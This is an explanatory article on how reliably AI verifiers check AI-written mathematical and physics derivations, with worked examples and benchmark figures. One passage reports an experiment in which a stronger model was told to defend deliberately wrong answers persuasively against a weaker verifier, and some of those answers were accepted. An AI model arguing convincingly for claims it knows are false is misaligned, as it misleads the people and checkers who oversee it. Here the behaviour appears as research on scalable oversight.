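# When an AI verifier shares the generator's blind spots: the limits of checking AI-produced derivations in mathematics and physics

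## What does it mean to check an AI-produced derivation?

In mathematics and physics, a derivation is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a result. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write derivations of research length, and another model is often the first to read them. The model that writes a derivation is called the generator, and the model, program or person that judges it is called the verifier. A check ends when the verifier accepts or rejects the derivation, and that verdict is only as reliable as the verifier's record of getting such verdicts right.

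Every model has blind spots, kinds of error that it reliably fails to notice. A verifier's blind spot does harm mainly when the generator shares it, meaning that the generator makes that kind of error and the verifier fails to notice it. The verifier's acceptance is then no evidence that the derivation is free of that error.

### Four outcomes, and what an acceptance is worth

Checking a derivation has four possible outcomes: a correct derivation can pass (a true acceptance) or fail (a false rejection), and a wrong one can fail (a true rejection) or pass (a false acceptance). The verdict alone does not show which has occurred. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for AI systems, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". The work had included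 exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT for verification, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, and experts later found an error in one attempt that the company had been confident about. This was a false acceptance by OpenAI, regardless of ChatGPT's verdict on the attempt.

Two rates describe a verifier. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong derivations it passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct ones it fails. The two can differ greatly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, reports a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% for one language model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. On a different test, a specialised verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

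The probability that an accepted derivation is wrong depends on the generator's error rate as well as the verifier's two error rates. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong derivations and fails 10% of correct ones, and it checks 1,000 derivations from each of three generators.

| Generator's share correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
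| 80% | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% |

The verifier is the same in every row. In general, if e is the generator's error rate, A the false-acceptance rate and R the false-rejection rate, the wrong share of what gets through is

eA / (eA + (1 − e)(1 − R)).

As e approaches one, this share approaches one too, unless A is zero. So a verifier that does well on problems the generator mostly solves can be nearly useless on problems the generator mostly gets wrong, even if its own two rates do not move. (On harder problems they probably do move, and for the worse.)

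In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the complementary figure, the correct share of what the verifier accepts, which they call its precision. They subtract the generator's own accuracy from it to get the "verifier gain". In the bottom row of the table, the correct share rises from 10% to 33%, a gain of 23 percentage points, but two in three accepted derivations are still wrong. Retrying does not raise this share further. Lu and colleagues point out that if the generator keeps producing attempts until one passes, the expected correctness of that attempt converges on the same precision.

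Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had results close to that bottom row. In December 2025 the company ran it on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database still listed as open, and an AI screened the solutions before human graders saw them. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that Aletheia claimed solutions to 212 of the problems. Mathematicians could give a clear grade to 200 of those, and 137 (68.5%) were wrong. If each problem counts as one attempt, at most 625 attempts were wrong before screening, so the screen passed at least 22% of the wrong ones. That is not a terrible filter, but very few of the solutions it screened were correct.

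Which of the two errors matters more depends on what happens after the check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers a model that filters candidate solutions before a few experts read them. A wrong candidate that gets through takes up some of an expert's time, but a rare valid solution that the filter rejects is lost. The paper therefore proposes capping the false-rejection rate at a low level and filtering out as many wrong candidates as that cap allows. If no expert reads the candidates that pass, false acceptances matter more, because a wrong derivation is then treated as an established result.

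### Valid steps, internal consistency, correctness

"Is this derivation right?" runs together several questions, and a verifier can answer one of them well while leaving the others alone.

Checking a derivation can mean checking whether each step follows. Mathematicians have had an exact version of this test for about a century. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which every statement B either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or is preceded by both A and "A implies B". Applying this definition requires no judgement, so a program can do the checking.

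A derivation as a whole is internally consistent if its assumptions, steps and results do not contradict one another. For example, a derivation about a rolling ball might assume on its first page that the ball does not slip, then use the friction formula for a sliding ball on its fourth. Each page may follow from what it assumes, but the two assumptions cannot both hold. A consistent derivation can also contain a step that does not follow. An argument that checks ten cases and then asserts the general rule may contradict nothing, and its conclusion may even be true, but the ten cases do not prove the rule.

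A correct result must not only be consistent but also follow from the right assumptions and answer the question that was asked. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, calls consistency checks "necessary, but not sufficient". While working for Amazon's drone programme, he looked into collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof that it worked. The proof assumed two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Cook remarks that nobody would need the software if aircraft behaved like that.

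In mathematics, a derivation with correct steps can still fail, usually because it answers a related question instead of the one asked. Of Aletheia's 200 gradable answers, 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős meant, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. The other 50 correct answers would have passed a verifier that checked only the steps. Of the 13, five were seemingly new solutions, and the other eight were for problems that already had a solution in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

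### A sphere on a slope

A textbook problem shows that a derivation can be consistent and still be wrong. A solid sphere of mass m and radius r rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ. What is its acceleration a?

A worked solution on a wiki at MIT starts from Newton's laws. Gravity pulls the sphere along the slope with force mg sin θ, and friction f at the point of contact pulls the other way:

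mg sin θ − f = ma.

Friction also makes the sphere turn about its centre:

fr = Iα,

where α is the angular acceleration and I the moment of inertia, a measure of how hard the body is to set spinning. Because the sphere does not slip, a = αr. Eliminating f and α leaves

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mr²).

The only missing quantity is the moment of inertia, I. For a solid sphere, I = 2/5 mr², so a = 5/7 g sin θ. If the generator instead uses 2/3 mr², the value for a thin hollow sphere, it gets a = 3/5 g sin θ. On a 30° slope, that gives 2.9 m/s² instead of the correct 3.5 m/s². The mistake is easy to make; the study site Fiveable lists the two constants on neighbouring lines.

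The wrong answer passes the usual checks. I/mr² is a pure number with either constant, so a has the units of g. The flat-slope limit is also correct, because the sine vanishes at θ = 0 and the sphere stays where it is.

Energy conservation looks like a more serious test. After the sphere has rolled a distance x from rest, it has lost potential energy mgx sin θ. Static friction turns none of this into heat, so all of it must reappear as motion. The generator's acceleration gives v² = 2ax = 6/5 gx sin θ. The sphere spins at ω = v/r, and its kinetic energy is

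½mv² + ½Iω² = ½mv²(1 + 2/3) = 5/6 mv² = mgx sin θ.

The energy balances exactly, but it would balance for any constant. If I = kmr², then v² = 2gx sin θ/(1 + k) and the kinetic energy is ½(1 + k)mv², so k cancels. An energy check that uses only the generator's own numbers therefore cannot detect an error in k. If the verifier uses the correct constant for the kinetic energy and keeps the generator's speed, the total is 7/10 mv², or 0.84 mgx sin θ, which is 16% less than the potential energy released. This second check uses the same equation, but it detects the error because the constant no longer comes from the derivation being tested.

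A verifier that works from memory is therefore useful only if the constant it supplies is correct. If it shares the generator's blind spot and also produces 2/3 mr² for a solid sphere, it agrees with every line and passes the derivation.

Working out the moment of inertia from its definition exposes the error. I is the sum, over all the mass in the body, of the squared distance from the axis. For an axis along z,

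I = ∫(x² + y²) dm.

A sphere is the same in every direction, so the integrals of x², y² and z² are equal, and each is a third of ∫s² dm, where s is the distance from the centre. Hence I = 2/3 ∫s² dm. In a thin shell all the mass lies at s = r, the integral is mr², and I = 2/3 mr². In a uniform solid sphere the layer between s and s + ds has mass (3m/r³)s² ds, so

∫s² dm = (3m/r³) ∫₀ʳ s⁴ ds = 3/5 mr²,

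and I = 2/3 × 3/5 mr² = 2/5 mr². The generator's constant is what comes out if one puts all the mass on the surface. Its derivation is a flawless answer to a question about a hollow ball.

By Hilbert's standard, the derivation did contain a bad step, since the constant was neither an axiom nor a consequence of anything earlier. But physicists quote standard constants all the time, and a verifier that failed every derivation for doing so would reject most correct work. The derivation is also inconsistent, because "uniform solid sphere" and "I = 2/3 mr²" contradict each other, but only given the definition of I, which the generator had not written down. A check confined to the page therefore has nothing to compare the constant with.

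### Kinds of verifier

The candidates differ mainly in where they would get that constant.

- The same model, in a second pass or a fresh session, draws on the same training that produced the error.
- Another model may have learned the right constant, or may have the same gap.
- A symbolic or numerical program can compute the integral, provided someone gives it the definition and describes the right body.
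- A proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof, written in a logical language, with a small trusted program called the kernel; given I = 2/3 mr² as a hypothesis, it would accept a = 3/5 g sin θ, and rightly.
- A human expert can ask whether the constant belongs to this body, but reads slowly and also makes mistakes.
- An experiment needs no constant: Montana State University's *Rolling Bodies on Incline* describes a classroom demonstration in which different objects roll down a ramp, and a solid ball beats a hollow one.

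People combine these. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, ran one problem in economic theory through a single model that checked itself, a pair in which a second model tried to refute the first, and a team of agents with a reviewer. The pair caught three of its own false claims. The single model produced the most finished-looking text, with the least checking behind it. Koren writes of self-checking that "a model cannot flag an error it does not perceive". The test covered one problem, one pairing of models and one operator, so it shows that these outcomes can happen but gives little evidence of how often they do.

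### Why the question is pressing

The quality of the writing used to help mathematicians spot bad proofs. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a bad mathematician would usually also be a bad mathematical writer and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". AI can write a wrong argument as fluently as a right one.

There is also far more AI-produced work to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, and the average result had taken computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts, in his own field of number theory. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo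 of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts overwhelming, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, an open polemic against the release, say that the marginal cost of producing arguments has fallen to "exactly zero". That is a slight overstatement, but they are right that arguments now take much less effort to write than to read, and physicists face the same problem.

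Some proofs are now too long for a person to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* quotes his view that no human could check it in print. Lean's kernel checked the proof and accepted it.

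Most derivations do not arrive in that form. DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers in OpenAI's release at 162, which leaves several hundred for experts or other models to check. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about the new results, and it rejected at least one of the high-profile ones as "a serious hallucination". He could not tell from its answer alone whether the rejection was correct.

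## Does the checker have to be as capable as the generator?

Many people who work on AI expect that a verifier can be less capable than the generator, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but anyone can check a filled-in grid. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applied the same idea to supervising AI. Subtle bugs in a large code base are hard to find, but once a second model points out a possible bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

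Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check quickly (in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). One such problem is whether 8,051 has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than 90. The certificate is 83, which one division confirms by giving 97 with no remainder. Someone trying the primes in order would need 23 divisions to find it. The gap widens fast as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly by any algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

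NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy for other problems. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Whether a weak verifier can check an AI-produced derivation therefore depends on what it has to establish.

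### Formal proofs, and proofs with gaps

A formal proof is a certificate in the full sense because an algorithm can decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof in a given formal system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding why it works, so a short program can check a proof that no living mathematician could have found.

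Ordinary derivations leave steps out. Suppose one contains the line "clearly, n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n". To check it, the verifier has to supply the missing proof. One way is to factor the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1). Of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. Divisibility by 5 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 5, so it is enough to try n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give 0, 0, 30, 240 and 1,020, all multiples of 5. The line is true, but to confirm it the verifier had to solve a small problem that the generator may not have solved.

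Such a gap can be any size. If the whole proof is the theorem followed by the word "clearly", the verifier has to solve the original problem. In the usual systems of logic, deciding whether a gap has a filling of at most n symbols is as hard as any problem in NP. A verifier that has to fill gaps therefore loses the advantage of checking a proof instead of finding one. If it fails to fill a gap, its failure doesn't show whether the step is false or only too hard, so it risks either rejecting valid steps or accepting false ones.

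Theories of step-by-step checking usually assume that a capable enough checker exists. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the verifier can check each new step "locally", given the problem and the preceding steps, which it may take as correct. The paper defines valid steps by a human expert's judgement and assumes that some verifier in the class under study always agrees with the expert.

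A generator that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes a 50-step derivation correctly only about 0.5% of the time. With a reliable step verifier, it can retry each step before going on, and most derivations then come out right. But a verifier that never accepts a wrong step can be much harder to learn. Balcan and colleagues consider a learner that must identify the correct verifier from a finite set of candidates. If the learner may both accept wrong steps and reject correct ones, its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it makes about ten mistakes with 1,024 candidates. If it must never accept a wrong step, some sets of 1,024 candidates can force it to make 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps.

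In this theory, the expert still has to fill any gap when judging whether a step "follows". The definition also doesn't require the steps to make progress towards an answer, so a derivation could pass at every line and never address the question.

In practice, a local check may have even less information to work with. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a language-model system for string theory calculations in which a separate model reviews single steps. This reviewer has its own computational tools, but it sees only the step and the earlier entries that the step declares as dependencies. In the earlier example, a ball rolls without slipping on page one but obeys the sliding-friction formula on page four. If the friction step does not declare the no-slip assumption, the reviewer cannot detect the conflict. The solver also decides which steps are important enough to send for review, so a step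 that it misjudges as harmless may get no local check. A second review works back through the whole solution from the answer, and it has to catch any such errors that the local check misses.

### Are the assumptions consistent?

Assumptions can contradict each other even when no contradiction appears on the page, because the contradiction may follow only from consequences that the generator never drew. Showing that the assumptions are consistent means showing that none of their infinitely many consequences is a contradiction.

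Deriving a contradiction from a set of assumptions proves that they are inconsistent, and a program can check the derivation. Failing to find a contradiction does not prove that they are consistent. A program that lists everything that follows from the assumptions will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one. Otherwise it will run forever, and an observer watching it can never tell whether a contradiction is still to come.

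Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program, however clever, can decide for every finite first-order theory whether it is consistent. A first-order theory is a set of assumptions about some domain of objects, written with "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". A program can list all the inconsistent finite theories. If another program could list the consistent ones, we could decide whether any given theory is consistent by running both programs until one of them listed it. So no program can list all the consistent theories, and no scheme of checkable certificates can cover them all.

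There are useful exceptions. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any first-order statement about the real numbers with addition and multiplication is true, and showed that the same is possible for Euclidean geometry. If a derivation assumes only finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in real unknowns, a program can in principle decide whether they can all hold at once, although it may take impractically long.

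A verifier can also certify that assumptions are consistent by exhibiting a model, which in logic means a structure in which they are all true. Valid reasoning never leads from truths to a falsehood, so assumptions that are all true of some structure cannot lead to a contradiction. For example, one might assume that an operation is associative, has an identity and inverses, and depends on order for at least one pair of elements. The six ways of rearranging three objects, combined by performing one after another, satisfy all these assumptions, and a table of 36 entries is enough to check this.

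According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic in his dissertation. One consequence is that every consistent first-order theory has a model. But the model may be infinite, and the theorem provides no general way for the verifier to find one and check it. Mathematicians usually build infinite models inside another theory, such as set theory, so the certificate of consistency depends on that other theory being consistent too.

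For a physical theory, the difficulty starts before the search for a model, because a model has to satisfy a definite list of assumptions. *DualityCert* (2026) points out that many central results of formal quantum field theory and string theory do not come from a fixed set of axioms, and that physicists in these fields, usually without experimental data, judge proposals mainly by consistency checks. Its program tests proposed dualities, which are claims that two different-looking theories describe the same physics. It computes quantities that must agree on both sides and issues a "consistency certificate" if at least one test passes and none fails. These tests are sensible, but the certificate shows only that they found no contradiction and does not exhibit a model.

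Even a real model would not make a derivation correct: the faulty equations for the rolling sphere have one, the thin hollow ball.

### Gödel's second theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency, provided that an algorithm can recognise the system's axioms and a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can be done in it. This can look like a proof that a verifier must be at least as strong as the generator.

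This limits what F can prove, but leaves open what can be established about F by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a conclusive argument for consistency is possible for many theories. Gerhard Gentzen gave one in 1936 for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. He used a much weaker arithmetic plus one strong form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. His system was neither stronger overall than Peano arithmetic nor equal to it.

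A verifier also doesn't need to prove F consistent to check a proof in F, because it only has to compare lines with axioms. If the theorem did apply to verifiers, matching the generator would not be enough, since a system with exactly the same theorems as F cannot prove F's consistency either. In any case, the strength of a set of axioms has little to do with skill at finding mistakes. Two mathematicians can both work in standard set theory, and one can be far better at spotting a bad step.

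### The argument for parity

A better argument is that a verifier may be unable to find the error. Suppose the assumptions of a derivation are contradictory, but only a particular chain of reasoning reveals the contradiction. A verifier that cannot carry out that chain will find nothing wrong, however long it searches, and will accept the derivation if it accepts whenever it finds nothing wrong. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports a corresponding experimental finding that an external verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator.

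The generator's ability makes checking harder. A good generator avoids the contradictions it can detect, so the ones left in its output tend to be those it can't. A weaker verifier then has to find contradictions that a stronger model missed.

A small example shows how a verifier can be blind in this way. A derivation assumes that there are positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b², and gives a = 114,243 and b = 80,782. A verifier that works with only ten significant digits squares the first number, doubles the square of the second, and gets 1.305146305 × 10¹⁰ both times. It accepts the pair, but the exact values are 13,051,463,049 and 13,051,463,048. Other pairs have an even smaller relative difference, so a verifier that used more digits would still accept some wrong pairs.

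A child who knows that an odd number times an odd number is odd can reject any claimed solution of a² = 2b² in positive whole numbers where a is odd, because 2b² is even. The same idea rules out every other solution. If a is even, b must be even too, so halving both gives a smaller solution. The halving could then be repeated forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers.

The argument is right that a verifier without the relevant chain of reasoning accepts a flawed derivation, but it does not establish that the missing chain must be as hard as the generator's work. It also assumes that the verifier must find the contradiction alone. Leike's point about bugs counts against that, because someone else may find the contradiction and show it to a verifier that could never have found it but can easily confirm it. Generators also make some errors that they were capable of seeing.

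### A weak verifier that is good enough

Some verifiers work very well with much less ability than the generator. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a test for matrix products. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the generator outputs the matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51) as their product AB. The last entry should be 50.

To avoid multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random vector t whose entries are 0 or 1, computes Bt, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Ct. If C is right, the two always agree. Here there are four possible choices of t.

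| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

At least half of the 0/1 vectors t expose an error in C, whatever the matrix's size. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a short proof in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row j and column k. With every other coordinate of t fixed, changing the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dt by a non-zero amount, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds with probability below one in a million.

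For 2×2 matrices this saves no work. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, and a round of the test takes at most three million. The generator's cleverness also makes no difference, because C is fixed before the verifier draws t. But if the verifier always used (1, 0), the wrong matrix above would pass every time.

### Questioning a stronger generator

An interactive proof extends this to a conversation, in which a weak verifier questions a generator of unlimited computing power, called the prover. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that are identical except possibly in colour, and the prover claims that their colours differ. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly, but if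 they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of getting ten answers right in a row is 1/1,024. The verifier can therefore test the claim without seeing the colours, as long as he can shuffle the balls in secret and keep an accurate record of what he did.

Formally, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast verifier can check any claim this way if a computer could settle it with a moderate amount of memory, however long that took. This class of claims is believed to be much larger than NP.

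These methods need a precise claim and a bound on the probability of false acceptance that holds for every prover strategy. A good average record is not enough, because a prover may produce exactly the arguments on which the verifier does badly. The claim must also be the right one. Freivalds' test checks whether AB = C, but not whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

Zhang and colleagues apply the scheme to a person questioning a language model, and they allow the person to make mistakes. Let q be the highest probability with which a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly. The check as actually performed then passes a false claim with probability at most

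1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies a running evidence value by the inverse of this bound, and one failed check ends the review. If the person accepts only when the value reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the prover adapts its answers to the questions.

More checks are not simply better, since each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. In a worked example with 20×20 matrices, the targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at most 10% false rejection. Four rounds of Freivalds' test leave the first bound at 6.5%. Five bring it down to 3.3%, with a true claim still accepted at least 91% of the time, and with six the second target is out of reach. (The figures for human reliability in this example are assumptions.)

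Spot checks do much worse. If a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements and violates one, a random check finds the violation with probability 1/100. A person who performs 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed random checks to reach the 5% target, so going through all 100 requirements would be quicker. The same is true of a 100-step derivation with one bad step. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because the random vector mixes the entries, so one wrong entry makes the test fail for half of all possible vectors. Nobody has a comparable way to mix the steps of an argument written in prose.

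The paper's experiments used language models on both sides and a looser procedure than the one in the theory. The verifier challenged whatever looked weakest and accepted when satisfied. In two stress tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%) in one test. In the other, Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

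That is a fairly good record for a weaker verifier, but it covers only two scripted strategies, so it doesn't set a bound for all possible strategies. Sonnet's honest mistakes were, if anything, harder to catch: on the same questions, Haiku accepted 7 of 47, or 15%. The numbers are small, and honest mistakes probably cluster on the harder questions. On 513 questions from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

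### Parity in which skill?

The verifier therefore does not need to be as capable as the generator overall. A more defensible requirement is that it can carry out at least one check that the error would fail. This can take a different skill from the one that produced the derivation. The colour-blind verifier, for example, needed to shuffle, and someone who cannot solve the equations for a rolling sphere can still race two balls down a ramp. Conversely, a model far better than the generator at physics in general can still misremember the constant.

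Stated like this, the claim risks being empty, because after any false acceptance one can say that the verifier lacked the skill, or had it and did not use it. The claim is informative only when somebody can specify the kind of error and the matching check beforehand, as Freivalds could. A request to find any mistake in a fifty-page derivation specifies neither. The verifier then needs whatever skill the actual error requires, and since nobody knows which skill that is, the obvious choice is a verifier with broad ability. In that situation, a reasonable rule of thumb is that the verifier should be about as capable overall as the generator, though this does not guarantee that it will find the error.

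Easy checks probably also become less useful as generators improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which compared 15 models as generators and verifiers, found that wrong answers from weak generators are easier to reject because they contain surface errors such as self-contradictions, and that stronger generators make fewer of these errors. A verifier that did well on an older generator by catching contradictions may therefore do worse on a newer one.

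## How well do current models find errors in mathematical and scientific reasoning?

Current models catch many errors in mathematical and scientific reasoning, but the share they catch depends heavily on which model wrote the text and how hard the problem is. A verifier's accuracy on one test is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another generator's work.

### Verifier, generator and problem

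*Variation in Verification* measured all three influences in one experiment. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o each made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. More than half of the problems were mathematics, and the rest tested college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning. Every model then judged up to eight of each model's solutions to each problem, half of them correct where possible. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer key.

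Far more errors got through when the generator was stronger. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the difference was not simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. The stronger model's wrong solutions tended to contain an early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by consistent reasoning from that mistake.

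Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On harder problems their own answers were wrong more often, so they rejected more correct solutions. In the hard group, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

Better solvers were also better verifiers on average, but this relationship changed with difficulty. On medium problems, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, where only 10% to 30% of attempts succeeded, verification accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B verifier with GPT-4o helped little on very hard problems or with strong generators, because in those cases neither verifier raised the share of correct solutions by more than about ten percentage points.

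These models are old by late-2026 standards. The drop in error detection also appeared with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so it is probably not limited to older models.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* tested newer models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one was right for 54.7% of the problems, but when the model chose among its own solutions, it chose a right one for only 41.9%, so on 11 problems it chose a wrong solution despite having produced a right one. A stronger verifier from another model family raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 (two problems). These changes fit the idea that a verifier has to be at least as capable as the generator, but they are so small that they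 could easily be due to chance.

Models can even be worse at checking than at solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports this for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The result is odd because a model can check a final answer by solving the problem itself and comparing. Suppose it solves 80% of the problems. Whenever its own answer is right, it will accept a right candidate and reject a wrong one, so it should judge at least about 80% of the candidates correctly. A verifier that does worse would do better to ignore the candidate's reasoning and compare only final answers. The paper also found that models often missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions, and that explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy.

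### Checking proofs

A proof usually has no final answer to compare, so the verifier has to read the argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven verifiers on 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a minor correction could fix. The table gives the results for six of the verifiers. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the verifier's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

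| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Intern-S2 | 61.3% | 4.8% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

If half the proofs that reach the verifier are wrong, these rates mean that 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepts are wrong, as are 39% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but in about a quarter of those cases its explanation did not match the experts' (see the last column), so an author who followed it might have changed the wrong part of the proof.

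The test used proofs that were harder to judge than a random sample. Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2 judge each candidate proof several times, dropped the ones it judged easily, and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. This selection probably made Intern-S2 in particular look worse than it would on ordinary proofs.

Two of the verifiers, GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2, failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 made 112 false acceptances and 95 false rejections, while Intern-S2 made 251 false acceptances and 17 false rejections. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A verifier has to decide which gaps in a proof matter, and these two models applied very different standards.

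Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments or false claims. Another 25 had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps. Only 11 misread the problem or pursued the wrong goal. These counts do not show which errors are hardest to notice, because they also depend on how common each kind was among the proofs. But when GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural, which suggests that a model may miss a kind of error in other proofs even if it rarely makes that error itself.

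Across the eleven models, better provers rejected more wrong proofs. On 31 exam problems that appeared in both the proving and the checking tests, the rank correlation between proving skill and rejecting wrong proofs was 0.78 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Better provers also tended to reject more correct proofs, and the correlation between proving skill and overall checking performance was only 0.21. These estimates are rough because they come from eleven models and 91 proofs, but choosing a verifier by its score as a solver looks unwise.

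Training a model specifically to check proofs can make it much more accurate. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 held-out proofs, its false-acceptance rate fell from 48.4% to 23.0% and its false-rejection rate from 23.9% to 18.6%. GPT-5.5 accepted slightly fewer of the wrong proofs (20.0%) but rejected about twice as many of the correct ones (36.8%).

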